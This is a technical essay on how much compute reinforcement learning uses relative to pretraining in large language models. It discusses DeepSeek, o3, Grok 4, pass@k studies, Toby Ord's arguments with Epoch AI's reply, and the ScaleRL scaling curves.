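By the end of 2025, DeepSeek considered this too little compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists insufficient post-training compute as one of three reasons open models had fallen behind closed ones on hard tasks. For V3.2, the company set a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". If the pre-training cost is that of the original V3 run, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 times the total used for R1.

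The 10% covers all of post-training. DeepSeek first used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics, programming and search. The specialists then generated training data for a single general model. This model was slightly weaker than the specialists in their own fields, and a further round of reinforcement learning removed the difference. As with R1, part of the compute trained weights that DeepSeek did not carry over into the final model.

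The 10% also leaves out the continued pretraining that came in between. V3.2 started from a later version of V3, which DeepSeek trained on another 946 billion tokens, about 6% of the 14.8 trillion in V3's original pretraining, to adapt it to a way of processing long texts that takes less compute. A developer who counts continued pretraining as post-training would therefore report a noticeably larger share for the same model.

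*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a new base model in two versions. The larger has 49 billion active weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3's. Even if post-training stays at the same percentage of pretraining, it therefore uses much more compute. At 10%, V4's post-training would take about 30% as much compute as V3's entire pretraining.

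V4 also shows that post-training and reinforcement learning are becoming more distinct. DeepSeek again trained specialists with GRPO, but it merged them into a general model by on-policy distillation, in which the general model writes an answer and training moves its probabilities for each token towards a specialist's. The model learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but the target for each token comes from a teacher instead of a reward. In this respect the method is closer to AlphaZero, whose search supplied a target for every position.

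### Was the ability already in the base?

If reinforcement learning at 3.6% of the base's GPU-hours can raise a score from 15.6% to 77.9%, perhaps the base could already solve the problems and only needed to do so more consistently. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea by giving base models up to several hundred tries at each problem and counting a problem as within a model's reach if the model solved it at least once.

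They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, all trained directly from the base model, as R1-Zero was. For programming and images, they started from models that already had some fine-tuning. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on the larger mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 on AIME.

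With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher than the base models on every benchmark. Their lead shrank as the number of attempts, k, grew, and the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME, one trained model led by almost 30 points at k = 1 but lost that lead as k grew.

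The most detailed figures come from a run in which Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

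By step 450, the trained model was almost three times as likely as the base to solve a new problem on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 than the base. The base also solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. On AIME, the 7-billion-weight base solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming tasks, the base solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

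Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but causes it to lose some rare ones. They explain that pretraining both makes learning possible and limits it. Almost every attempt stays close to what the base model would write, and those that stray far are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. AlphaZero had no pretrained prior to keep it near familiar play.

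The table also supports a milder reading, that some of the narrowing may come from training too long on too little data. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, so the model was mostly fitting the 2,000 problems it had seen. Over the same steps, pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points.

The decline was not universal either. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 on MATH500, an easier benchmark. The base model's score of 96.2% left little room for improvement.

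### Lucky guesses and large k

With 1,024 attempts at a problem, a model could easily be right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has less than a 2% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, but a 64% chance in 1,024. A model whose reasoning is worthless could therefore look capable at large k just because its guesses are varied.

Yue and colleagues checked this by reading solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they looked at those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had 25 such problems and produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed 12 problems whose answers the base model sometimes guessed without any reasoning. Of the hard problems they could judge, the base model had a sound solution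 for five of six and the trained model for four of six.

These checks make it unlikely that luck explains the whole effect. The programming results support this, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident. But six AIME problems is a very small sample, and a solution judged sound can still contain errors. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as examples of correct reasoning reaches the right answer, 73, only because two mistakes cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 when the sum is 2,024, and then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 when the sum is 905. The method is right, so the example still shows that the base model could approach the problem correctly, but it also shows that flawed solutions can reach the right answer, and a large k gives them more chances to do so.

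The phrase "already in the base" has a deeper problem. A language model gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually produce every possible solution, including ones that nobody has yet found. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are well within an ordinary budget. That is a reasonable cutoff, but it makes the dispute about how often the base model solves a problem.

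If a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, it will fail the test at k = 1,024 about 99% of the time. If reinforcement learning then raised its success rate to 50%, almost anyone would call that a new ability, even though the base model always had some chance of producing the solution. The test can therefore show that a solution was within the base model's reach, but a failure means only that the solution was rare.

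High pass@k is also of limited use to a user, because someone has to pick out the correct answer from hundreds of wrong ones. A test suite can do this for code, but for most questions people ask, only the first answer counts, and reinforcement learning clearly improves it.

The comparison does not cover R1-Zero itself. Yue and colleagues' longest controlled run used a far smaller model and about 460,000 rollouts, roughly a twelfth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million. Still, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek hold a fairly similar view. They write that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can bring out.

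### Longer training and new combinations

One reply is that most of these runs were too short to lead to anything new. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, reported that much longer reinforcement learning can increase coverage, the share of problems solved within a large number of attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually put their models ahead of the base model. In their own run, pass@256 fell at each checkpoint, which suggests it would not. But that run used the same 2,000 problems throughout, so the result may not hold for longer training on a broader set.

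Another reply is that a model can combine old skills into new ones. Shen and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues (2025) as evidence that this happens through reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues also found in their own chess experiments that training could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent before.

Combination matters because the success rates of independent steps multiply. If a task has ten such steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is 22%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the task on 35% of single attempts. With 20 steps, the base model succeeds about once in a million attempts and its pass@256 is close to zero, while the trained model still succeeds on 12% of single attempts.

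In this example, training made the model more reliable at steps it already knew and taught it no new ones, which is what Yue and colleagues mean by better sampling. The trained model can now do a task that the base model could not do in any realistic number of attempts. Whether that counts as a new ability depends mostly on the length of the task. The benchmarks Yue and colleagues used consist largely of problems that the base model could solve within a few hundred attempts, so they would miss most gains of this kind.

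### A test with gains and losses

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that both sides are partly right. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and the already post-trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run lasted 200 steps and used about 1.6 million rollouts. They then measured pass@1024 on several kinds of task.

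The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen base model rarely solved, training on mathematics alone raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics training data, the change in coverage on a set of programming problems reversed direction.

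They suggest one mechanism for both outcomes. A model picks a strategy and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning changes how often it picks each one. If training promotes a strategy that works but that the base model rarely chose, coverage grows. If training suppresses the only strategies that work on some problem, the model can no longer solve that problem, no matter how many attempts it gets.

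They also prove a bound for a simplified model in which an attempt succeeds whenever its strategy is valid. Suppose training suppresses every valid strategy on 10% of the problems, and the base model has at least about a 0.4% chance of picking a valid strategy on at least 97.5% of the problems. Then the base model must lead by more than 5 points at pass@1024, even if the trained model is well ahead at pass@1.

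To look at strategies directly, they collected 16 answers from the Qwen model before and after training on each of 240 questions, and used a language model to sort the answers by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's used binary search, which is much faster on long lists.

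This is suggestive, but 16 answers are too few to show that the base model lacked a strategy. A strategy that the base model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16, and one that it uses in 1% has an 85% chance. Cheng and colleagues' own theory can also explain the gain on BoxNet without any new strategies.

Their results show that reinforcement learning does not always narrow what a model can solve. It is still unclear whether it ever creates a strategy that the base model would practically never have used. Researchers could test this by searching many thousands of the base model's answers for approaches that otherwise appear only after training, using problems where a program can check each answer.

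## o3 and Grok 4: reinforcement learning grows towards the size of pretraining

DeepSeek used about 5% as many GPU-hours on R1 as on its base model. Other developers were increasing their reinforcement learning compute by factors of ten, and by July 2025 xAI described a run that used about as much compute as pretraining. These companies mostly published ratios and charts without units, so nearly all the absolute figures for their models are estimates by outsiders.

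### Ten times o1

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, with a chart showing that the model's AIME score rose steadily with training compute. Its successor, o3, came out in April 2025. In a passage about reinforcement learning, OpenAI (2025) reported "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute, but gave no unit or total.

*How far can reasoning models scale*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, argues that the phrase almost certainly does not cover pretraining. On a chart from the launch, the earliest version of o1 had about 10,000 times less compute than the final o3, yet it scored around 25% on AIME. If the chart counted all training, and o3's total was near 10^25 FLOP, that early version would have had 10^21. According to a comparison in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that is about as much as GPT-2's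 whole training run used, and a model of that size would be hopeless at competition mathematics. The chart therefore most likely starts counting after pretraining.

It is still unclear what amount of compute OpenAI multiplied by ten. Epoch AI looked for clues in other models. It started with DeepSeek-R1 and estimated that its reinforcement learning had generated 2 trillion tokens and used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek's own figures show that this estimate was far too high. All of R1's training took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s, which perform at most about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. Even at full speed, that allows only 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and reinforcement learning runs far below full speed. In a different analysis, Epoch AI assumes that it reaches 5 to 20% of the peak, which would put R1's total at 1% to 3% of V3's pretraining compute.

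Reinforcement learning used an even smaller share of compute in two other models. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra spent 140,000 GPU-hours on it, which Epoch AI puts at less than 1% of its base model's pretraining compute. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was below 0.01%. But both models had first learned to imitate solutions written by other reasoning models, so they benefited from reinforcement learning that other developers had already done. Their shares are therefore a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning o1 needed.

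Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI concluded that o1, and most likely o3, used less compute for reasoning training than the largest training runs of the time. That seems right, although nobody outside OpenAI can say how much less.

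### Grok 4 and "pretraining scale"

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) is more specific about the size of the run. The company used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute of any earlier run. It had also extended its checkable tasks well beyond mathematics and code, and made its training six times as compute-efficient. If that gain came on top of the tenfold increase, the run was worth up to sixty times the earlier one. xAI did not specify whether it did, or whether "compute" meant FLOP or GPU-hours.

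Reports of the launch describe different tenfold comparisons. The Information reported that Grok 4 received ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed that the run used ten times more compute than any rival's, while Elon Musk said that training increased tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. Musk's second figure can hardly refer to total training compute. If reinforcement learning grew from 10% of pretraining compute to 100%, and pretraining stayed the same, the total grew from 1.1 to 2 times pretraining compute, a factor of 1.8.

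The claim that the two stages were about equal comes from a chart in xAI's launch video. As with Olmo 3, it matters a great deal whether they were equal in GPU-hours or in FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak in pretraining and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, equal GPU-hours would mean half as many FLOP for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At 35% for pretraining and 5% for reinforcement learning, it would be a seventh as many.

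Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's entire training took 246 million hours on H100 processors, cost $490 million, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which made it the largest known training run at the time. It warns that xAI's statements are often vague. The hours and FLOP estimates are consistent only if the chips averaged 57% of their 16-bit peak, well above what Epoch AI assumes elsewhere, or if much of the work used faster 8-bit arithmetic. Either estimate could plausibly be off by a factor of two or three.

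### Several flagships from one base

Training a copy of a base model leaves the original weights intact, so a developer can run reinforcement learning on one copy, release the result, and return to the original months later with more tasks and more compute. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI did this with GPT-4o. They say GPT-4o is the base of o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of progress in OpenAI's flagship models came from post-training alone. This is an outside analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, not a disclosure by OpenAI.

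Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Willison notes that o3 and another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, both have training data ending on May 31, 2024. A common base would explain this, but so would two bases pretrained on the same collection of text. Transformer reports that Epoch AI found GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier GPT release had used more than the one before. Reusing a base would also have made sense for a company short of processors. OpenAI had roughly 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by one estimate in the same article, and pretraining at the next scale up would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months.

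GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so its original pretraining cannot have covered text up to the end of that month. If it is o3's base, OpenAI must have continued its pretraining, which Kourabi and Patel believe is how OpenAI refreshes its models' knowledge. They note that Meta used a trillion tokens for mid-training in a recent model, and they expect that OpenAI uses five to ten trillion. Olmo 3's entire pretraining took 5.5 trillion. Models described as having "the same base" may therefore differ by a stage as large as another model's pretraining, and improvements can be credited to "post-training alone" only if that stage counts as post-training.

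Mid-training can also pass on earlier reinforcement learning. Developers save the rollouts from one model's reinforcement learning run and add them to the next model's training text, so the new model learns by imitation what the earlier model found by trial and error. As with R1, the new model's compute total does not include the compute used to produce those rollouts.

Sharing a base also changes how compute adds up, because pretraining happens only once. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and a developer trains three models from that base, with 1, 10 and 50 units of reinforcement learning. Counted separately, the models took 101, 110 and 150 units, or 361 in total, but the developer used only 161. A developer can therefore produce a new flagship with little additional compute, as long as reinforcement learning stays small compared with pretraining.

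### The arithmetic of catching up

If reinforcement learning uses a share s of the pretraining compute, then

total training compute = pretraining compute × (1 + s)

The table shows what happens when a developer repeatedly multiplies s by ten and leaves pretraining unchanged.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Total, with pretraining as 1 | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
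| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute and pretraining stays fixed, the first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning together roughly double total training compute. The third multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. Reinforcement learning can therefore grow a hundredfold only once with a relatively small increase in total compute.

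The step from o1 to o3 took about four months. At that pace, reinforcement learning compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, and Epoch AI expected in 2025 that it would catch up with the largest training runs in perhaps a year. Its growth would then have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year. The slowdown is a little more gradual if the developer keeps the same pretrained model, because all the added compute can go to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning and pretraining start with equal compute and the total grows fourfold a year, reinforcement learning can grow sevenfold in the first year and about 4.4-fold in the second.

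Epoch AI also pointed out that developers could run out of the hard problems with checkable answers that reinforcement learning needs, so processors may not be the limit. The experiments to find out which problems and rewards work might also cost more than the final run.

### How much can one reward teach?

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford has made two arguments that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. The first, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), is about information.

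Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord puts the new information at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A pass-or-fail reward, by contrast, arrives only once per rollout. If the rollout succeeds with probability p, the result carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

A pass/fail reward provides an average of at most 1 bit of information per attempt, when the success rate is 50%, and only 0.08 bits when the rate is 1% or 99%. Dead groups in GRPO, in which every attempt gets the same reward and so provides no learning signal, are an example of the same problem.

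One bit spread over a rollout of 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. An agent working on a long programming task may write a million tokens before it receives a reward, which makes the ratio about 3 million. Ord puts the reduction at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending on the length of the task.

R1-Zero provides a test of this. Its 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits (660 kilobytes) of information about whether its answers were correct. At 3 bits per token, V3's pretraining supplied about 5.5 terabytes, over 8 million times as much. Reinforcement learning used roughly 0.5% as many FLOP, so pretraining supplied about 40,000 times as much information per FLOP, well within Ord's range. Reinforcement learning still multiplied R1-Zero's AIME score by five.

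Ord's estimate of the information is therefore plausible, but it does not measure how useful the information is. Selecting one of a thousand strategies that a model already has takes only 10 bits, while describing the same strategy to a model that lacks it could take many thousands. As Ord notes, much of the information in pretraining also concerns details of little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty website comment. He presents his figures as upper limits on what a model could learn.

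Ord suspects that the main drawback of relying more on reinforcement learning is a loss of breadth. Reinforcement learning made DeepMind's programs superhuman at individual games, but what they learned in one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining taught GPT-3 and GPT-4 skills that their developers had not planned for, and Ord expects fewer such surprises from models trained with more reinforcement learning. The evidence so far is mixed. Cheng and colleagues' BoxNet result shows that training on mathematics can help with an unrelated task, although the model still failed most attempts.

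The argument also applies only to rewards that arrive once per rollout. On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for V4, gives a target for every token, although a developer must first train the teacher model. Developers may also not need to train on the longest tasks. Tillman (2026) reports in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving when they get far more compute per task than they used in training. If this holds widely, developers can train on shorter rollouts, which carry more information per token, and still improve the model's performance on longer tasks.

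### A million times more compute

Ord's second argument, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, is based on benchmark results in two graphs from the o1 announcement. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times more compute per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 16 percentage points in training and 30 when answering.

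At the slower rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 3.6 tenfold steps, which Ord rounds to four, or a factor of 10,000. The chart from the o3 launch gives a similar slope, with a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold steps. A rule of thumb follows:

increase in reinforcement learning ≈ (increase in compute per answer)²

By this rule, ten times more reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as three times more compute per answer. The rule fits the comparison of o1 with o3, because o3 needs about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3 on two other benchmarks, which Ord says would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. But OpenAI has not published such an increase, so the GPT-5 comparison does not test the rule.

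Ord uses two earlier studies, one of them on board games, to compare pretraining with compute per answer. They suggest that 100 times more pretraining has about the same effect as 1,000 times more compute per answer. Ord squares the 1,000 to convert it to reinforcement learning, so matching 100 times more pretraining would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining than the one before.

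The early increases in reinforcement learning compute added little to the total cost of training because they started from almost nothing. Ord estimates that this compute had already grown about a millionfold by late 2025 while at most doubling the total cost. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. For Grok 4, he calculates, it would mean replacing each GPU in xAI's cluster with five new data centers the size of that cluster. He was less sure how much further reinforcement learning could grow at little added cost. In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he expected one more tenfold increase, and in the November preprint he allowed for a hundredfold.

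He also argues that much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer answers, which the developer pays for at every use. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes was its base. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 6 points higher with answers of equal length and gained another 28 points with answers up to 30 times as long. Longer answers accounted for 82% of the improvement on those problems, 63% on graduate-level science questions and 92% on a mock AIME.

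These percentages measure how much of the improvement requires extra compute each time the model runs, not how much of it reinforcement learning caused. Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of the extra length, so the 28 points depend on both the training and the length.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that using more compute per answer is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. Its first objection is that the data are sparse. Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. His November preprint partly addressed this by including a version of the o1 chart with relative values marked. But the training curves still come from one company and one kind of mathematics test, and Ord knew of no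 others from OpenAI.

The other objection is that the slope can change. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it used a tiny share of total compute, and methods and training tasks have probably improved since. Epoch AI cites one study in which a better method's fitted compute curve had more than twice the slope of GRPO's, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3.

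A doubled slope would remove the squared relationship from Ord's argument, so matching a GPT generation would take 1,000 times more reinforcement learning rather than 1,000,000. For a developer that already spends equally on the two stages, that would multiply the total bill by about 500, while getting the same gain from 100 times more pretraining would multiply it by about 50. Epoch AI's objection could therefore make this step very expensive rather than impossible, but on Ord's other assumptions pretraining would still be ten times cheaper, provided there was enough good text to train on.

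Ord's exchange rate, however, applies only to gains that a developer can get from either reinforcement learning or more compute per answer. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning also lets models do long tasks that they could not do before with any amount of compute per answer. The exchange rate doesn't cover those tasks, so the comparison understates what reinforcement learning adds.

Finally, Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of running models at a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold per year. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total price fell only threefold, or about fivefold over a full year at that rate. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the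 smaller, cheaper models behind part of the general trend.

This is a good response to the worry that any particular ability will stay expensive. It is a much weaker response to Ord's argument about training, because cheaper answers do not reduce the cost of the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning for a developer that already uses as much compute for it as for pretraining.

### Where the split stood in 2026

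In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but had not reached that point. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel described more variation between companies. They put post-training compute at under 5% of pretraining compute for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and around 5% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Both figures are outside estimates with no stated unit. DeepSeek's own figure for V3.2 was higher, at more than 10% of the pretraining cost.

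The clearest disclosure since then concerns Beam, which the American company Reflection AI introduced in October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports from Reflection's announcement that the company pretrained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 processors for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks. Pretraining therefore took at most 4.1 million GPU-hours and reinforcement learning about 7.1 million, at least 1.7 times as many.

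Reinforcement learning may still have used fewer FLOP than pretraining. Reflection reported more than 100 million rollouts. If the base model was pretrained on, say, 20 trillion tokens, then under the 6N and 8N rules, 100 million rollouts would need to average 150,000 tokens each to match pretraining. Agents sometimes write that much, but it would be a very high average.

Reflection reported that results kept improving as it added compute, but the large share did not put Beam ahead of its competitors. *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, shows Beam behind DeepSeek's similarly sized V4.1 Flash on seven of nine tests in the company's own comparison. Reflection instead advertises low running costs. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the company is betting businesses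 will care most about how few tokens a model needs to finish a task. Ord worried that reinforcement learning improves results mainly through longer answers. Reflection hopes to use it partly to shorten them, so that spending once on training reduces the cost of every later use.

Lambert thinks that Beam is no longer unusual and that, on balance, reinforcement learning now takes more compute than pretraining, much of it for generating rollouts. He describes large runs that occupy more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks at a time. His judgment is informed, but the industry publishes few totals, and the claim probably holds better for GPU-hours than for FLOP. An earlier lecture, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), compares the situation with pretraining at the start of 2023, when pretraining was becoming too expensive for most researchers.

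## The ScaleRL study: how results rise with reinforcement-learning compute

Ord and Epoch AI disagreed about how quickly results rise with reinforcement learning compute, but both had to argue from a few charts that gave no absolute amounts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provided the first large public set of measurements. The team, from Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 processors to compare training methods, and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They found that the score follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and that the early part of a stable run predicts the rest.

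### Models, tasks and runs

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion weights. The team first fine-tuned it on 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning, so unlike R1-Zero, it was not a raw base model when reinforcement learning began. The model then trained on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each step used 48 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

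To measure progress, the team set aside 1,000 problems at random. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of them 16 times, and its score was the share of correct attempts.

Tests of a single design choice took about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each. Tests of the full recipe took 16,000, which is more than eight days on the 80 processors of a typical run. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero, though on newer processors and with a far smaller model. It had 7,400 steps of 2,048 attempts each, or about 15 million in all, nearly three times as many as R1-Zero made. At 16 attempts per problem, that is enough to go through the training set about 18 times. The team also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active weights, for about 50,000 GPU-hours.

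### The curve

Khatri and colleagues describe each run with the formula

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the score at that point. R0 is the score before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R0 to A. B sets how steeply the score rises around that midpoint.

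Suppose a model starts at 0.20, its ceiling is 0.60, B is 1 and Cmid is 10,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

If each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies compute by ten, this curve looks straight in the middle and flat at the end. Between the last two rows, compute rises by 900,000 GPU-hours and the result improves by 3 points.

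Rearranging the formula shows where the flattening comes from:

(R − R0) / (A − R) = (C / Cmid)^B

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. With B = 1, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this ratio by ten, from 0.1 at 1,000 GPU-hours to 1 at 10,000, 10 at 100,000 and 100 at a million. The last tenfold increase adds little because by then there is little left to gain.

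A larger B means the rise happens over a narrower range of compute. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81 times as much compute when B = 1, and 9 times as much when B = 2. B depends on the tasks as well as the method. In a run on both mathematics and code, the fitted B was 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code, so going from 10% to 90% of the gain took 8.5 times as much compute for mathematics and 56 times as much for code.

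An S-shaped curve is a natural choice for a score that must stay between 0 and 1, and it is not specific to reinforcement learning. *Universal scaling law* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar curves for benchmark accuracy in pretraining.

### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

The team left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, when the score rises fast and does not yet follow the curve. They then tried every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800, in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 possible midpoints, found the best B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest error.

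For the longest run, the ScaleRL study fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 0.645. Scores from the second half of the run were close to the predicted curve. For Scout, the study fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours, and the prediction remained accurate up to 45,000.

The ScaleRL study also fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, in which the distance to the ceiling shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in compute. On the same part of the longest run, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500 lowered that ceiling to 0.74, while the S-curve's ceiling was 0.645 both times.

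This is good evidence for the S-curve, but the 100,000-hour check was easier than it sounds. With the published values (a Cmid of 10,909 and a B of 1.70), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and about 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore added at most 3 points, and the successful prediction was mainly that the score would stay nearly flat. Scout was a somewhat harder test because its curve still had to rise from 90% to 98% of the total gain.

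Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, and the team treats differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

### What raised the ceiling and what only saved time

In slides presented at a 2026 conference, Khatri and colleagues sort the main choices into two groups. The loss function and numerical precision raised the performance ceiling. The method of overlapping generation with training and the selection of problems during the run mostly affected how fast the model reached it. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised the ceiling.

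Numerical precision had a surprisingly large effect. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. When the team computed the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic in both programs, the mismatch shrank and the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

The loss function determines what happens to tokens whose probability has already changed a lot. GRPO and its variant DAPO clip the update, so a token stops contributing once its probability has changed beyond a set limit. CISPO, the loss used in ScaleRL, limits the token's weight but keeps it in the update. CISPO reached a clearly higher performance ceiling than DAPO and was much less sensitive to the exact limit chosen.

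In GRPO's favour, the ScaleRL study found similar results whether it divided the advantage by the standard deviation within the group, as GRPO does, by the standard deviation across the whole batch, or not at all. The Olmo 3 team removed this division.

The table gives the fitted values for some of the larger runs. All of them use the ScaleRL recipe.

| Run | Ceiling A | B | Cmid, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
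| 8 billion weights, 768 attempts per step | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Same model, 2,048 attempts per step | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Same model, longer answers (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
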